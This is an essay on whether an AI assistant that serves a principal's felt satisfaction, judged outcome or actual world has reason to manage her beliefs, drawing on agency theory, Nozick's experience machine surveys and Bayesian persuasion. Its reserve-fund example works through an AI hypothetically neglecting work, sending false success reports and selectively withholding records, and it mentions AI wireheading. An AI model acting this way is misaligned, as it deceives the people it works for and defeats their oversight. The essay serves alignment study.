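# Serving a principal's experiences or the actual world: when an AI gains by managing what its principal believes

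## Three things a principal's utility could be about

Artificial intelligence (AI) systems now manage accounts, write software and answer letters for people, then report back on how the work went. The builder of such a system could have it aim at how satisfied the person feels, how well the person thinks things have gone, or how things have actually gone. These usually rise and fall together, since people tend to approve of good work and feel better for it. They diverge when the system controls part of what the person sees. A system scored on satisfaction or approval can then raise its score by *belief management*, which means choosing what the person sees or hears for the sake of the beliefs or feelings this produces. One proposed remedy is to have the AI serve people's preferences about the actual world, including the parts nobody observes. Whether that would keep the AI honest depends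 on what a preference about the world is and which of these preferences the AI serves.

### Delegating to something that knows more

Economists call the person who hands over a task the *principal* and whoever carries it out the *agent*. LaCroix (2026), in *Relative Principals, Pluralistic Alignment, and the Structural Value Alignment Problem*, applies this framework to AI, with the AI system as the agent. The principal can be a user, designer or company the system works for, and LaCroix also counts people the system affects. For questions of deception, it is enough to define the principal more narrowly as the person or group on whose behalf the AI acts.

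Delegation usually leaves the principal with less information than the agent. The principal may be unable to see what the agent does, which economists call hidden action or moral hazard. She may also be unable to tell beforehand what the agent is like, which they call hidden information or adverse selection. LaCroix argues that even when the two have identical incentives, a gap in information can lead the agent to act in a way the principal does not want. The gap is probably wide with AI. *Governing AI Agents* (2025), which applies the economics and the common law of agency to AI, expects AI agents to have access to information that their human principals lack.

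Suppose an assistant runs an emergency reserve fund for a principal who sees only the assistant's reports. She is in a worse position than the principal in a common economic model of hidden action, which *Contracting With a Reinforcement Learning Agent by Playing Trick or Treat* (2024) describes. That principal cannot see the agent's actions but does see their outcomes, and so can promise a payment for each possible outcome. The fund's owner sees neither, so any reward she offers can depend only on what the assistant writes. *Multi-Agent Systems Should be Treated as Principal-Agent Problems* (2026) describes delegation among AI systems similarly. The agent finishes the task and reports back, possibly selectively, and if it holds private information, its optimal strategy may be to withhold or distort it. Which strategy is optimal depends on what the agent maximizes.

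### What a utility function ranks

A *utility function* gives each possible outcome a number, higher for the outcomes that someone prefers. The numbers also reflect how strong the preferences are. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015) illustrates this with someone choosing a holiday who likes Cardiff best, then Bangkok, then Amsterdam. We can set Amsterdam at 0 and Cardiff at 1. If Bangkok for certain seems as good to this person as a lottery with a 3/4 chance of Cardiff and a 1/4 chance of Amsterdam, Bangkok gets 3/4, because the lottery's value is 3/4 × 1 + 1/4 × 0. This sum, each outcome's utility times its probability, is the lottery's *expected utility*. The end points are arbitrary. With Amsterdam at 1 and Cardiff at 5, Bangkok would get 4, and the function would express the same preferences.

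Every utility function has a *domain*, the set of things it ranks. In the example, the domain is a set of holidays. Decision theory requires the ranking to be consistent, so that someone who prefers Cardiff to Bangkok and Bangkok to Amsterdam also prefers Cardiff to Amsterdam, but it puts very few limits on what the domain should contain. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* (2022), most contemporary authors let an outcome include any facts about the decision-maker's situation that matter to her, so a full description would technically cover the entire world she finds herself in. The theory doesn't specify which facts matter to her. For the owner of the reserve fund, there are at least three candidates.

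Her utility could be about *felt satisfaction*, which is how good her experience is from the inside, whatever caused it. On this domain, a sound fund and a bankrupt one have the same utility if she feels equally satisfied with both. This domain also allows for *wireheading*, which means raising a reward or pleasure signal directly, without bringing about what the signal is there to track. The word comes from science fiction about people who stimulate the brain's reward centre through an implanted wire. An assistant that secretly gave its principal a euphoric drug would be wireheading her, and it would not need to lie to her. Few people would say that felt satisfaction is all they want from a fund manager, but whether anyone's preferences are only about experience is an old dispute, centred on the experience machine thought experiment.

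Her utility could instead be about the *judged outcome*, which is the value she expects the outcome to have, given what she believes. This is different from feeling satisfied, though the two are easy to confuse. The drugged principal may feel wonderful even though she knows her money is gone and judges the outcome to be terrible. An anxious principal may be quite sure the fund is safe and still lie awake worrying.

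Or her utility could be about the *world history*, which is everything that actually happens over time, including what nobody observes. Such a preference is *world-directed*, meaning that she wants something to be so, not merely to seem so. *The Pointers Problem*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, argues that human values are mostly like this. People care about the happiness of strangers they will never meet, and if an AI tricks someone into thinking things are great, "that does not make things great." The essay opens with an example in which a person misjudges a world even though the AI doesn't intend to deceive. The AI shows the person pictures of possible worlds and asks for a ranking. In one of those worlds a genocide is under way in a distant country, but the pictures happen not to show it, so the person ranks that world as high as a peaceful one. When the pictures include news broadcasts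 showing mass graves, the person ranks the world low. From these answers the AI may conclude that people want genocides kept out of the news.

An AI does not know the whole world history either, and has to work with probabilities of its own. One might suspect that the judged outcome and the world history then amount to the same target. They do not, because the principal's beliefs enter only one of the two calculations. Write *u*(*h*) for the value of a history *h*. An AI that serves the actual world looks for the policy with the highest

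Σ *P*(*h*) × *u*(*h*),

where *P* is the AI's own probability for each history if it follows that policy. An AI that serves the judged outcome has to work out what the principal will believe after reading a set of reports *r*. Her judgment will be

*J*(*r*) = Σ *B*(*h* | *r*) × *u*(*h*),

where *B* is her probability for each history once she has read them, and the AI looks for the policy with the highest expected *J*. The same *u* appears in both formulas. But a report can raise *J* simply by changing *B*, while in the sum over *P* a report counts only for what it changes in the world or for being itself something the principal values or minds.

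Defining utility over world histories raises another difficulty. People's values refer to things as their own picture of the world divides it up, and part of that picture may match nothing real. *The Pointers Problem* asks what an AI should do for someone who values the happiness of ghosts. This person wants the ghosts themselves to be happy, rather than to believe that they are, but there are no ghosts. A reserve fund is easier because it exists, but "sound" is still a human category that someone must connect to balances and liabilities before an AI can aim for it. Being unable to observe something does not in itself prevent an agent's utility from depending on it. *Model-based Utility Functions* (2011) works through a simple agent whose utility depends on a feature of its environment that it never observes directly and has to infer.

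### Copying a utility function copies its domain

Suppose the designers try to make the assistant want whatever the principal wants by giving it her utility function. The assistant then also takes on the function's domain, the set of things it ranks. If her function ranks experiences, the assistant will treat a sound emergency fund as better than a failed one only so far as she feels the difference. Common sense about what emergency funds are for won't change this, because only experiences count toward the score. The copy does need one adjustment. When the principal thinks "I want to feel satisfied," she means herself, but an AI that copied the sentence word for word would aim at its own satisfaction, so the copied goal has to refer to hers.

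A human fund manager has professional pride, a conscience, and interests of his own. LaCroix argues that an artificial agent, by contrast, has no inherent values, only an objective function that people have programmed. This is a little too simple for systems that acquire their dispositions in training, because their designers choose a training signal but do not write the resulting goals. LaCroix is still right that people decide what the system is set up to pursue, and that decision can go wrong without anyone noticing. According to *the pointers problem distilled*, an AI that relies solely on people's statements about which possible world they rank higher will optimize for their estimates of their own values. The designers may have meant the objective to be about the world and collected judgments because those were what they could get. If so, the objective's domain has shifted from the world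 to people's judgments, though nobody chose to shift it.

### Final states and whole histories

"How things actually turn out" is ambiguous. It can mean the *final world state*, which is how everything stands at some closing moment, or it can mean the world history, which is the whole course of events up to and including that moment. (Decision theorists also use "state" for something else, namely the features of the world that a decision-maker cannot control, such as the weather.)

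Suppose the reserve fund collapses in March, the assistant hides the loss in its letters to the principal, and lucky investments restore the money by December. In another year, the fund stays sound and the letters are accurate. If both years end with the same balance, a utility function that depends only on the fund's state in December assigns them the same value. A utility function that ranks whole histories can also take into account the false letters and the months when the fund was empty and could not have covered an emergency.

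Any ranking of final states can be turned into a ranking of histories by ignoring everything before the end, but most rankings of histories cannot be turned into rankings of final states. The distinction blurs somewhat because final states contain records. The false letters are still in the principal's files in December, so a utility function over final states could give the year a lower score because of them. But the assistant could then recover the lost points by replacing the letters with better ones. Replacing them would not change the history, which would still include the assistant sending the false letters.

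The standard theorems of expected utility take a set of outcomes as given, and those outcomes may be states or histories, so the theorems do not settle which domain to use. Knowing that an agent's utility function is defined over histories also does little to predict its behavior, because a history includes everything the agent does, and the function can reward lying as easily as honesty.

### The reserve fund in numbers

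At the end of the year the fund is either sound, which is worth 10 to the principal, or failed, which is worth 0. The fund ends up sound with probability 0.7 if the assistant works diligently and 0.2 if it neglects the work. The assistant knows the state of the fund when it writes its report, and nothing the principal does after reading the report can change that state. Three policies are of interest.

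| Policy | Chance that the fund is sound | What the assistant reports | World value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diligent and truthful | 0.7 | Success or failure, as the case may be | 7 |
| Diligent, always reports success | 0.7 | Success | 7 |
| Negligent, always reports success | 0.2 | Success | 2 |

The world values are expected utilities. Diligent work gives 0.7 × 10 + 0.3 × 0 = 7, and neglect gives 0.2 × 10 + 0.8 × 0 = 2. An assistant that always reports success will send a false report three times in ten if it is diligent and eight times in ten if it is negligent, but the reports don't change how well the fund does, so they don't enter the calculation.

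So on these numbers, an AI that serves the fund's actual condition has a strong motive to do the work but no motive either to tell the truth or to lie. The two policies tie at 7 because the numbers reflect only the value of the fund's final condition. A principal who also minds being lied to has preferences about the history, and for her the truthful policy would be better. How the policies rank on judged outcome or felt satisfaction depends on whether the principal believes what she reads.

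### Beliefs, preferences and self-deception

Belief management changes what the principal thinks she is getting, but not her utility function. An assistant could also change her values. It could talk her out of caring about emergencies until a failed fund no longer strikes her as a loss. She would then correctly believe that the money is gone, and not mind. That raises the separate question of whether the AI ought to serve the preferences she had before or the ones she has now.

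The boundary takes care to draw in practice because false beliefs produce new wants. If the principal is told that a failing mine is a safe investment, she will want shares in it. The Effective Altruism Forum post *distinctions when discussing utility functions* separates a *terminal* utility function, which describes someone's ultimate values, from a *proximal* one, which describes preferences over particular states of the world or actions. The lie about the mine changes her proximal preferences about what to buy, but she still wants a fund that will be there in an emergency, so the lie belongs with belief management.

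An AI can also deceive itself without deceiving its principal. If the assistant's utility depends on its own observations, such as a balance it reads off a screen, it can do well by tampering with the screen, even though the principal may know exactly how little is left in the fund. *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014) predicts that agents whose utility functions depend only on observations will delude themselves in this way. Its examples are the reinforcement-learning and goal-seeking agents that the computer scientists Mark Ring and Laurent Orseau had analysed. An agent that raises its own reward signal like this is wireheading.

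## The experience machine and the deceived businessman

If people wanted only certain experiences, an assistant that kept its principal content with false reports would be giving her what she wants. The most famous argument that people want more than experiences is a thought experiment from the 1970s. Philosophers have mostly used it to argue about *well-being*, or how good a life is for the person who lives it. An AI that serves preferences instead needs to know whether people want their lives to be real.

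### Nozick's machine

In *The Experience Machine*, a passage from *Anarchy, State, and Utopia*, the philosopher Robert Nozick (1974) imagined a machine that could give you any experience you wanted. You would float in a tank with electrodes on your brain while neuropsychologists made it seem to you that you had found a new friend or were writing a great novel. You would choose two years of experiences from a large library, then come out for ten minutes or ten hours to choose the next two years. While in the tank, you would think it was all really happening. Other people could plug in too, so you wouldn't have to stay out to look after them. Nozick asks whether you would plug in and expects you to refuse.

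Nozick gives three reasons not to plug in. First, people want to do certain things, not just have the experience of doing them. Second, they want to be a certain sort of person. He thinks there is no answer to whether someone who has spent years in the tank is brave or kind, so he calls plugging in "a kind of suicide." Third, the machine confines people to a man-made reality and cuts them off from anything deeper.

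Nozick then imagines machines that supply what the experience machine lacks. A *transformation machine* would turn you into any sort of person you wanted to be. A *result machine* would produce in the world any result that you would have produced. He finds these disturbing too, because they live our lives for us. A capable AI assistant is a modest version of the result machine. People's preferences about the actual world can include preferences about who does what in it. Few people mind having someone else run their reserve fund, but a person who wanted to write a novel would not get what she wanted if an assistant wrote it for her, even if it told her truthfully that it had.

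In *The Examined Life* (1989), Nozick revised the thought experiment so that you plug in for the rest of your life, friendly and trustworthy beings from another galaxy run the machines, and you forget having made the choice. He asks whether plugging in would be the very best life, or tie for best, on the grounds that only how a life feels from the inside matters. He is not asking whether it would be better than a life of torture.

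In the same book, Nozick gives an example without a machine. Few of us, he writes, would wish for our children a life of great satisfactions that rested entirely on deceptions they would never detect. Critics praise such a person's art but snicker behind his back, his apparently faithful partner has secret affairs, and his apparently loving children detest him. He takes pleasure in the praise, fidelity and love because he thinks they are real, but he wants them actually "to be so." The people around him give him this pleasure while frustrating his world-directed preference.

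### From refusing the machine to a theory of well-being

Nozick's argument is usually read as an attack on *hedonism*, the theory that only pleasure and pain make a life good or bad for the person living it. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Experience Machine*, the argument applies equally to every *mental-state theory* of well-being, meaning any theory on which things can be good or bad for you only through your experience. On these theories, winning a Nobel Prize makes your life better only through its effect on your state of mind. One such theory holds that your life goes better the more you believe you are getting what you want. This theory corresponds to the judged outcome, and hedonism corresponds to felt satisfaction. In the tank you would do well by both theories, because you would feel proud of your novel and be sure that you had written it.

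Some philosophers have read the argument as a deduction. On this reading, if the vast majority of reasonable people value reality in addition to pleasure, then reality is good for people in itself. The vast majority do value it, so hedonism is false. The encyclopedia rejects this argument because what people value does not by itself show what is valuable. Most people value wealth, but someone who doesn't care about it isn't thereby making a mistake.

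A more careful version of the argument is an inference to the best explanation. Many people care about reality for its own sake, and the best explanation is that reality is good for them. A critic can defeat this argument by finding a better explanation of why people refuse to enter the machine.

Bramble (2016), in *The Experience Machine*, thinks both versions misread Nozick. He reconstructs the argument from two premises, that plugging in would not be best for you and that hedonism entails it would be. On his reading, Nozick asks what you would choose only to prompt an intuition about what would be good for you. This reading has support in the 1989 text, where Nozick says that connection to actuality matters "whether or not we desire it." Bramble reports that Fred Feldman, a hedonist, reads the 1974 passage differently, pointing out that it never mentions well-being and is almost entirely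 about what matters to us and what we would choose. Bramble finds this reading uncharitable, but an AI serving preferences would use the claim about what matters to people.

### Two lives that feel the same

The experience machine offers extra pleasure in exchange for reality, but other thought experiments keep the pleasure equal. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a 1994 example by Shelly Kagan, in which a successful businessman is happy because his family loves him and his colleagues and community respect him. In a second version, his life feels exactly the same to him, but all these people are deceiving him for their own gain. The two lives contain the same pleasure, so a hedonist has to count them as equally good for him. Most people feel that the undeceived life is better.

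The businessman is a closer model of belief management than the man in the tank. His surroundings are real, but he has false beliefs about a few important matters, and other people maintain those beliefs because they profit from them. An assistant that sends its principal cheerful letters about a bankrupt fund does the same thing on a smaller scale. The deceived businessman feels as satisfied as his undeceived counterpart and judges his life to be just as good, so an AI aiming at either his satisfaction or his judgment of his life would be indifferent between the two lives.

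Roger Crisp (2006) used the machine to make a similar comparison between two lives. One is pleasant and freely chosen, and includes writing a great novel, making scientific discoveries, courage and love. The other feels identical but takes place entirely inside the machine. Eden Lin (2016) argues that this is the right way to use the machine, because the lives then differ only in their contact with reality. *Freebie Problem* (Weijers and Nicholls 2018) presents Lin's version as one in which nobody cares about or depends on the person in the machine, so no one else is worse off for his being there.

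The title of those slides refers to a weakness in the comparison. Both lives are equally pleasant, so someone who chooses the real one gives up no pleasure. Even someone 99 percent sure hedonism was true would do best to choose the real life, since there is a 1 percent chance that reality adds something and no chance that it takes anything away. So the choice doesn't show how much pleasure anyone would give up for reality, or even whether they believe reality has value.

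### How many people refuse, and why

In *Nozick's experience machine is dead, long live the experience machine!*, Dan Weijers (2013) surveyed first-year students in two marketing and two philosophy classes, giving each student one of seven scenarios. Of the 79 who read Nozick's 1974 version, 66 (84 percent) preferred reality.

Some of those who refused had plainly not accepted the terms of the story. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that 34 percent of refusers showed *imaginative resistance*, meaning they rejected something the scenario stipulates, for example by worrying that the machine would break down. Another 10 percent added things the scenario doesn't contain, and 9 percent objected that coming out every two years would be depressing. Discounting the 10 percent may be unfair, because Weijers included people who found the machine "scary or unnatural," and its artificiality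 is one of Nozick's own reasons for refusing. But even if we discard all three groups and assume they don't overlap, about 31 refusals remain against 13 acceptances, a ratio of more than two to one.

Philosophers don't seem to be much better than laypeople at accepting the thought experiment's stipulations. In a study by Guido Löhr (2018), which the encyclopedia summarizes, imaginative failures affected 46 percent of the philosophers who chose reality and 39 percent of the laypeople who did. The philosophers also gave inconsistent answers across versions of the machine, and were only slightly more consistent than laypeople.

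Bramble replies that worries about faulty machines are irrelevant, because we can ask whether it would be best for someone to have plugged in to a machine that in fact never fails, instead of asking what anyone would choose. He thinks most people still say no. Some philosophers, taking up Nozick's remark about suicide, suggest that the machine would have to erase so much memory that the person who plugged in would not survive. Bramble answers that if someone connected you in your sleep, there would be no choice to erase from your memory, and being connected still doesn't seem best for you.

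Hindriks and Douven (2018) found that 29 percent of people chose pleasure when a machine provided it and 53 percent did when an "experience pill" provided it. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, this is partly because pills are familiar and partly because this pill doesn't change how people perceive the world. They would feel better than their situation warrants but still know what their situation was. The pill resembles wireheading, and the machine resembles belief management. The difference in acceptance is some evidence that people object more to being deluded than to artificial pleasure, though the machine's novelty could explain part of it.

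### Status quo bias

*Status quo bias* is an irrational preference for keeping things as they are. Readers of Nozick's story start out in reality, so a reader with this bias would refuse the machine even if they didn't care about reality. In 1994, Adam Kolber suggested testing for this by asking people whether they would leave a machine they were already connected to.

In *If you like it, does it matter if it's real?*, Felipe de Brigard (2010) asked undergraduates to imagine that a stranger comes to their door and explains that their life so far has been a computer program. The stranger says the operators connected them by mistake, and they can either stay connected, with their memory of the conversation removed, or "go back to your real life" (quoted in McConnell Center's *a response to experience machine*, 2022).

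The results depended on what the students were told about their real lives. The Chronicle of Higher Education gives figures for three groups of 24 students each. Among those told nothing, 54 percent chose reality. Among those told they were really multimillionaire artists in Monaco, 50 percent did. Among those told they were really prisoners in a maximum-security prison in West Virginia, only 13 percent did.

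People often quote the 13 percent figure, which represents three students. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives it as the result of reversing Nozick's scenario and doesn't mention the prison. This omission makes the reversal look far more dramatic than it was, since someone who cares a great deal about reality could still prefer an ordinary simulated life to a real prison. The other two figures are more informative but imprecise. In a group of 24, a result of 54 percent is compatible with a true share of about 35 to 72 percent.

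Rowland (2017), in *Our Intuitions about the Experience Machine*, objects that de Brigard reversed the status quo bias in the question rather than removing it, because the machine is the status quo for someone already connected to it.

Weijers tried to write a scenario that favored neither side. In it, a stranger called Boris learns that he has spent half his life in reality and half in a machine, without noticing the switches. Nearly all his most enjoyable experiences happened in the machine. Boris must pick one for the rest of his life, and the respondent says what would be "the best thing for Boris to do for himself," ignoring the effects on anyone else. Of 77 students, 55 percent chose the machine. Weijers concludes that the scenario gives no strong evidence for or against mental-state theories.

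However, this scenario differs from Nozick's in several ways. In *Experience Machine Experiments*, Weijers (2018) divides a gap of 40 percentage points into three steps. Removing irrelevant details from Nozick's story raised the share choosing the machine by 16 points. Having people choose for a stranger instead of themselves added 12, and dividing the stranger's past between machine and reality added another 12. Only the last step tests status quo bias directly, although choosing for a stranger probably weakens it too. On these figures, the bias is real but accounts for at most 24 of the 40 points.

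### When the machine is no more pleasant

Boris's machine also offers a much more enjoyable life than reality does. Rowland points out that someone could choose it for him and still believe that reality is good for people, if they think a large amount of pleasure is worth more. De Brigard's results fit this view. The prisoners and the millionaires would give up the same machine for the same contact with reality, yet far more people chose to leave for Monaco than for the prison.

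Rowland rewrote the scenario so that Boris would be equally happy either way. Half of his most enjoyable experiences now come from each kind of life, the machine is safe, and Boris can't carry on as before. Rowland put this version to 81 people on Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks, and 73 (90 percent) said Boris should choose the real life. Seven of the other eight had either ticked the wrong box or thought the machine would be safer or more pleasant.

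Respondents could not answer that the two lives were equally good, which is what a hedonist should say. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls this a mistake that "severely undermines" the study. Rowland has a fairly good reply. Everyone had to explain their choice, and only one of the 73 said it made no difference which life they chose. Most wrote that reality mattered in itself. Also, if respondents had been indifferent, they should have split about evenly between the two boxes.

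The problem remains that respondents in Rowland's survey gave up nothing by choosing reality, but this weakens the philosophical argument more than the case for an honest AI. A philosopher wants to know whether reality has value, and a choice that requires no sacrifice can't settle that. An assistant deciding between a true report and an equally pleasing false one only needs to know which its principal would prefer. If the truth were unpleasant, the assistant would also need to know how strong her preference is, which Rowland's survey doesn't measure. We can't work this out by comparing Rowland's 90 percent with the 45 percent who chose reality in Weijers's version, because the two surveys used different wording and different kinds of respondents.

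### Duties to other people

Katarzyna de Lazari-Radek and Peter Singer (2014) argue that moral judgments distort our comparison of lives that feel identical to the people living them. On their view, as the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains it, a real novelist or scientist contributes something to the world, while a person in a tank does not. We notice that the real life is morally better and wrongly conclude that it is also better for the person living it. Some of Weijers's respondents gave openly moral reasons for refusing, such as "I can't because I have responsibilities to others."

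Nozick tried to prevent this by letting everyone else plug in too. The encyclopedia casts doubt on whether such instructions work, since being told to set a moral concern aside doesn't mean that we can. Bramble says most commentators believe people can judge well-being alone, but he concedes that the matter is "hardly resolved." De Lazari-Radek and Singer's explanation also fits the businessman less well. He can run the same company and support the same family whether or not they love him, so his deceived life need not contribute any less. But morality could distort our judgment of him in another way, since we may be reacting to the fact that his family is wronging him.

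Relationships may explain part of what looked like status quo bias. Basil Smith (2011) argued that de Brigard's respondents would lose everyone they knew by leaving the machine. To test how much relationships matter, Weijers later surveyed 140 Americans on Mechanical Turk, and 42 percent said that accepting a permanent place in a machine would be the best thing to do for themselves. He told another 101 people that all their family and friends had already accepted places in machines of their own, and that they would never be in contact with them again, inside or out. The share accepting rose to 68 percent.

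These figures can be read in two ways. Many people who seem biased toward the status quo are attached to particular real people, which isn't a bias. But most respondents would also choose simulated versions of their family and friends over a real life without them. So reality seems to matter to many people largely because of who is in it.

### Where the wish for reality comes from

Matthew Silverstein (2000) defends hedonism by explaining why we find the experience machine repellent. As Bramble sets out the explanation, desires that lead to happiness grow stronger over time. Wanting to stay in touch with the real world usually makes people happier, so that desire strengthens, while the desire for happiness itself tends to lead people away from happiness and so weakens. Our intuitions about well-being follow our desires, so we come to see contact with reality as good in itself even if only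 happiness is.

The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy objects that this explanation depends on the theory that pleasure shapes all our desires. People who turn down a lifetime of bliss look like a counterexample, so the theory's defenders have to say that these people unconsciously desire pleasure. The encyclopedia accepts a weaker version, in which pleasure explains part of the refusals. Nozick tells his readers to ignore the distress of plugging in, but that distress can still deter them, much as dread leads people to put off going to the dentist.

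In Crisp's evolutionary explanation, early humans who valued honesty and genuineness were harder to deceive and understood their surroundings better, so we may have inherited the attitude because it was useful, whether or not reality is good for us. Bramble asks how wanting something for yourself would make it seem good for people in general, and which of our intuitions about well-being would survive this kind of explanation. He also offers himself as a counterexample, since he finds it obvious that plugging in would not be best for him but doubts that he desires reality as such.

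Feldman instead accepts that plugging in may be bad for you. On his *truth-adjusted hedonism*, pleasure taken in something false adds less to a life than the same pleasure taken in something true. Pleasure is still the only good on this view, but you can't tell how well a person's life is going from her feelings alone. An AI that aimed at truth-adjusted pleasure would have to check the fund as well as its principal's mood.

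### What is good for people and what people want

Whether reality is good for people is still disputed. De Brigard (2025), in *Reality Doesn't Matter*, still attributes the refusals to status quo bias and risk aversion, and cites people who find fulfillment in virtual environments such as Second Life, though whether such environments are real is a further question. Everyday opinion doesn't clearly support Nozick either. Kneer and Haybron (2024), in *Happiness and well-being*, tested how people use expressions such as "happy," "doing well" and "good life," and found that participants' answers depended far more on a person's state of mind than on the person's external circumstances.

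Kelly Inglis (2021) asked people at a Chinese university about a future in which every sentient being is connected to a machine that supplies a constant high. Only 5.3 percent thought it a good future to aim for, according to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy. This seems to support the other side, but the machine doesn't simulate a world. Respondents may have been rejecting an empty experience, which would be little evidence about whether they would mind a false one.

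An AI that serves preferences can leave this dispute unsettled, because it needs only the weaker claim that many people prefer reality. Some objections to Nozick are consistent with that claim or even support it. A person who refuses the machine because of her responsibilities is expressing a preference about the actual world, even though her refusal isn't evidence about well-being. Silverstein's explanation starts from the premise that people want to stay in touch with reality. Imaginative resistance is a more serious problem, since someone who refuses the machine only for fear that it will break down might gladly accept one she trusted.

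The difference between the survey questions also matters. Participants in some surveys said what they would choose, while participants in others judged what would be best for someone, which is a question about well-being.

| Survey | Situation | Question | Chose reality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weijers | In reality, offered the machine | Your own choice | 84% |
| Hindriks and Douven | In reality, offered the machine | Your own choice | 71% |
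| De Brigard | In the machine, real life unknown | Your own choice | 54% |
| De Brigard | In the machine, really a millionaire | Your own choice | 50% |
| De Brigard | In the machine, really a prisoner | Your own choice | 13% |
| Weijers | Half in each, machine more pleasant | Best for Boris | 45% |
| Rowland | Half in each, equally pleasant | Best for Boris | 90% |
| Weijers, 2018 | In reality, offered the machine | Best for you | 58% |
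| Weijers, 2018 | The same, with family and friends gone | Best for you | 32% |

Status quo bias also damages the weaker claim, and we can roughly estimate how much by assuming that some people always choose reality, some always choose the machine, and the rest stay wherever they are. In Weijers's survey, where people started in reality, 84 percent chose reality, so 16 percent always choose the machine. In de Brigard's survey, where people started in the machine, 54 percent chose reality when they knew nothing about it, so 54 percent always choose reality. The remaining 30 percent stay put. Smith's respondents, who came from two countries and more varied backgrounds, give a less favorable result. Weijers reports a figure of 71 percent, apparently the share who stayed in the machine when leaving meant starting life anew. Only 29 percent would then always choose reality and 55 percent would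 stay put, though some of those may have stayed for the sake of the people they knew.

The estimate is imprecise because it combines small surveys that asked different people differently worded questions. It suggests that status quo bias could account for a third to two thirds of the refusals. A firm preference for reality would still be common, but not as close to universal as philosophers long assumed.

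How much status quo bias matters for an AI depends on whether its principal is already deceived. Most principals are not living in a simulation, so an assistant that begins to deceive one of them moves her away from the status quo. If she would refuse that change, she prefers not to be deceived, even if her preference comes from a dislike of change. The bias is a bigger problem when the deception is already under way. Someone who has falsely believed for thirty years that her family loves her might choose to go on believing it if she could then forget the choice. An AI can't get clear guidance from the surveys in her case.

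### People who would plug in

Between 16 and 42 percent of respondents accepted the machine in the versions where they started in reality and their friends and family stayed there. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that if well-being consists in getting what you want, these people would have better lives inside the machine. Suppose one of them owns the reserve fund and really does care only about her own experiences. An assistant that copies her utility function then has no reason to be honest with her except for the effect on how she feels. Telling an AI to serve people's actual preferences doesn't protect a principal like her from being deceived.

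If she wants good experiences over her whole life, she will still usually need to know the truth about her money, because a cheerful letter won't help her once she can't pay the rent. Nozick's machine removes this problem by guaranteeing later experiences, which no ordinary assistant can do. The people who accepted the machine also knew what it was. An assistant that deceives its principal without asking has no such consent, and it can't infer consent just because some people in a survey would have given it.

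The assistant also can't easily tell whether its principal wants the truth or would prefer a pleasant illusion. If it tells the truth to someone who would have preferred the illusion, she will know and can ask for something different next time, whereas someone who wanted the truth and was deceived won't know she has anything to complain about.

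## When it pays to manage the principal's beliefs

With the reserve fund's numbers, an assistant that serves the fund's actual condition gains nothing from a false report. An assistant that aims at the judged outcome can gain a lot from one, because its score is the value the principal expects the fund to have. How much it gains depends on how she forms beliefs from reports.

### Taking good news at face value

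As before, a sound fund is worth 10 and a failed one 0. The chance of a sound fund is 0.7 with diligence and 0.2 with neglect. Suppose a truthful assistant attaches bank records that the principal can check, so she fully believes whatever it reports. Diligence with truthful reports then has an expected judged utility of 7, the same as its world value.

Suppose also that when there are no records and an assistant tells her the fund is sound, she gives this a *credence*, or degree of belief, of 0.9. An assistant that reports success every year without records therefore scores 0.9 × 10 = 9.

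An assistant that serves the principal's experiences scores 9 whether or not it does the work. If the work carries any penalty, such as computing time that counts against its score, it does best to neglect the fund and report success. An assistant that serves the fund's actual condition gains 5 by working, so it would neglect the fund only if the penalty were larger than 5.

With a credence of *c* instead of 0.9, the false reports score 10*c*, so they beat honest diligence when *c* is above 0.7, the success rate of honest work. An assistant that could keep the fund sound 95 percent of the time would score 9.5 by telling the truth, so it would have no reason to lie to this principal unless doing the work lowered its score by more than 0.5.

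The threshold disappears if truthful assistants have no records to attach. The principal then gives every report of success a credence of 0.9, whether it is true or false. An honest assistant admits failure three years in ten, so it averages 0.7 × 9 = 6.3, while the liar still gets 9. More generally, if good news leaves her with credence *c* and bad news with credence *f*, a diligent assistant that reports honestly averages 10 × (0.7*c* + 0.3*f*), and one that always reports good news gets 10*c*. The difference is 3 × (*c* − *f*). An assistant therefore gains from false reports whenever good news leaves her more confident than bad news does, as it would almost anyone who reads the reports.

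An assistant that does have records can do better still by sending them when the fund is sound and sending only a claim of success when the fund has failed, for an average of 0.7 × 10 + 0.3 × 9 = 9.7. Every document it sends is genuine, so she would find out only if she noticed that the records are missing in bad years.

### A principal who knows the policy

A more careful principal would ask how likely she was to get this report if the fund had failed. She would use *Bayes' rule*, the standard formula for revising probabilities, and multiply the odds that the fund is sound by the probability of the report if the fund is sound, divided by its probability if the fund has failed. An assistant that always reports success sends the same letter in both cases, so this ratio is 1 and the odds don't change. If she knows that the assistant always reports success, her credence is 0.7 and her judged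 utility is 7 when she also knows that it is diligent, and 0.2 and 2 when she knows that it is negligent. These are the fund's real values, so the assistant no longer gains by lying.

Lying only some of the time doesn't help either. Suppose a diligent assistant reports every success and hides one failure in three. Reports of success then arrive with probability 0.7 + 0.1 = 0.8, and a principal who knows this gives them a credence of 0.7/0.8 = 0.875. Reports of failure arrive with probability 0.2 and leave her with a credence of 0. Her average credence is 0.8 × 0.875 + 0.2 × 0 = 0.7 again. (A credence of 0.9 would be correct for a diligent assistant that hid about 26 percent of its failures. The trusting principal's mistake is to extend it to one that hides them all.)

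The general result is that a Bayesian's expected *posterior*, her belief after the report, equals her *prior*, her belief before it. For any history *h*, averaging her posterior over the possible reports *r* gives

Σ *P*(*r*) × *B*(*h* | *r*) = Σ *P*(*r* | *h*) × *P*(*h*) = *P*(*h*),

because the probabilities of the various reports, given *h*, add up to 1. Lipnowski and Mathevet (2015), in *Disclosure to a Psychological Audience*, state this result together with its converse, which they take from work by Emir Kamenica and Matthew Gentzkow. Any spread of posteriors that averages out to the prior can come from some way of choosing what to report. An assistant can therefore decide how far the principal's beliefs will spread, but it can't move their average. Judged utility is a sum of utilities weighted by credences, so its average can't move either.

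This protection depends on the principal's prior being right. Suppose she thinks diligent work succeeds nine times in ten. Truthful reports would lower her judged utility to an average of 7, while silence would leave it at 9. The assistant can therefore exploit her wrong prior by telling her nothing, even though she reasons perfectly from it.

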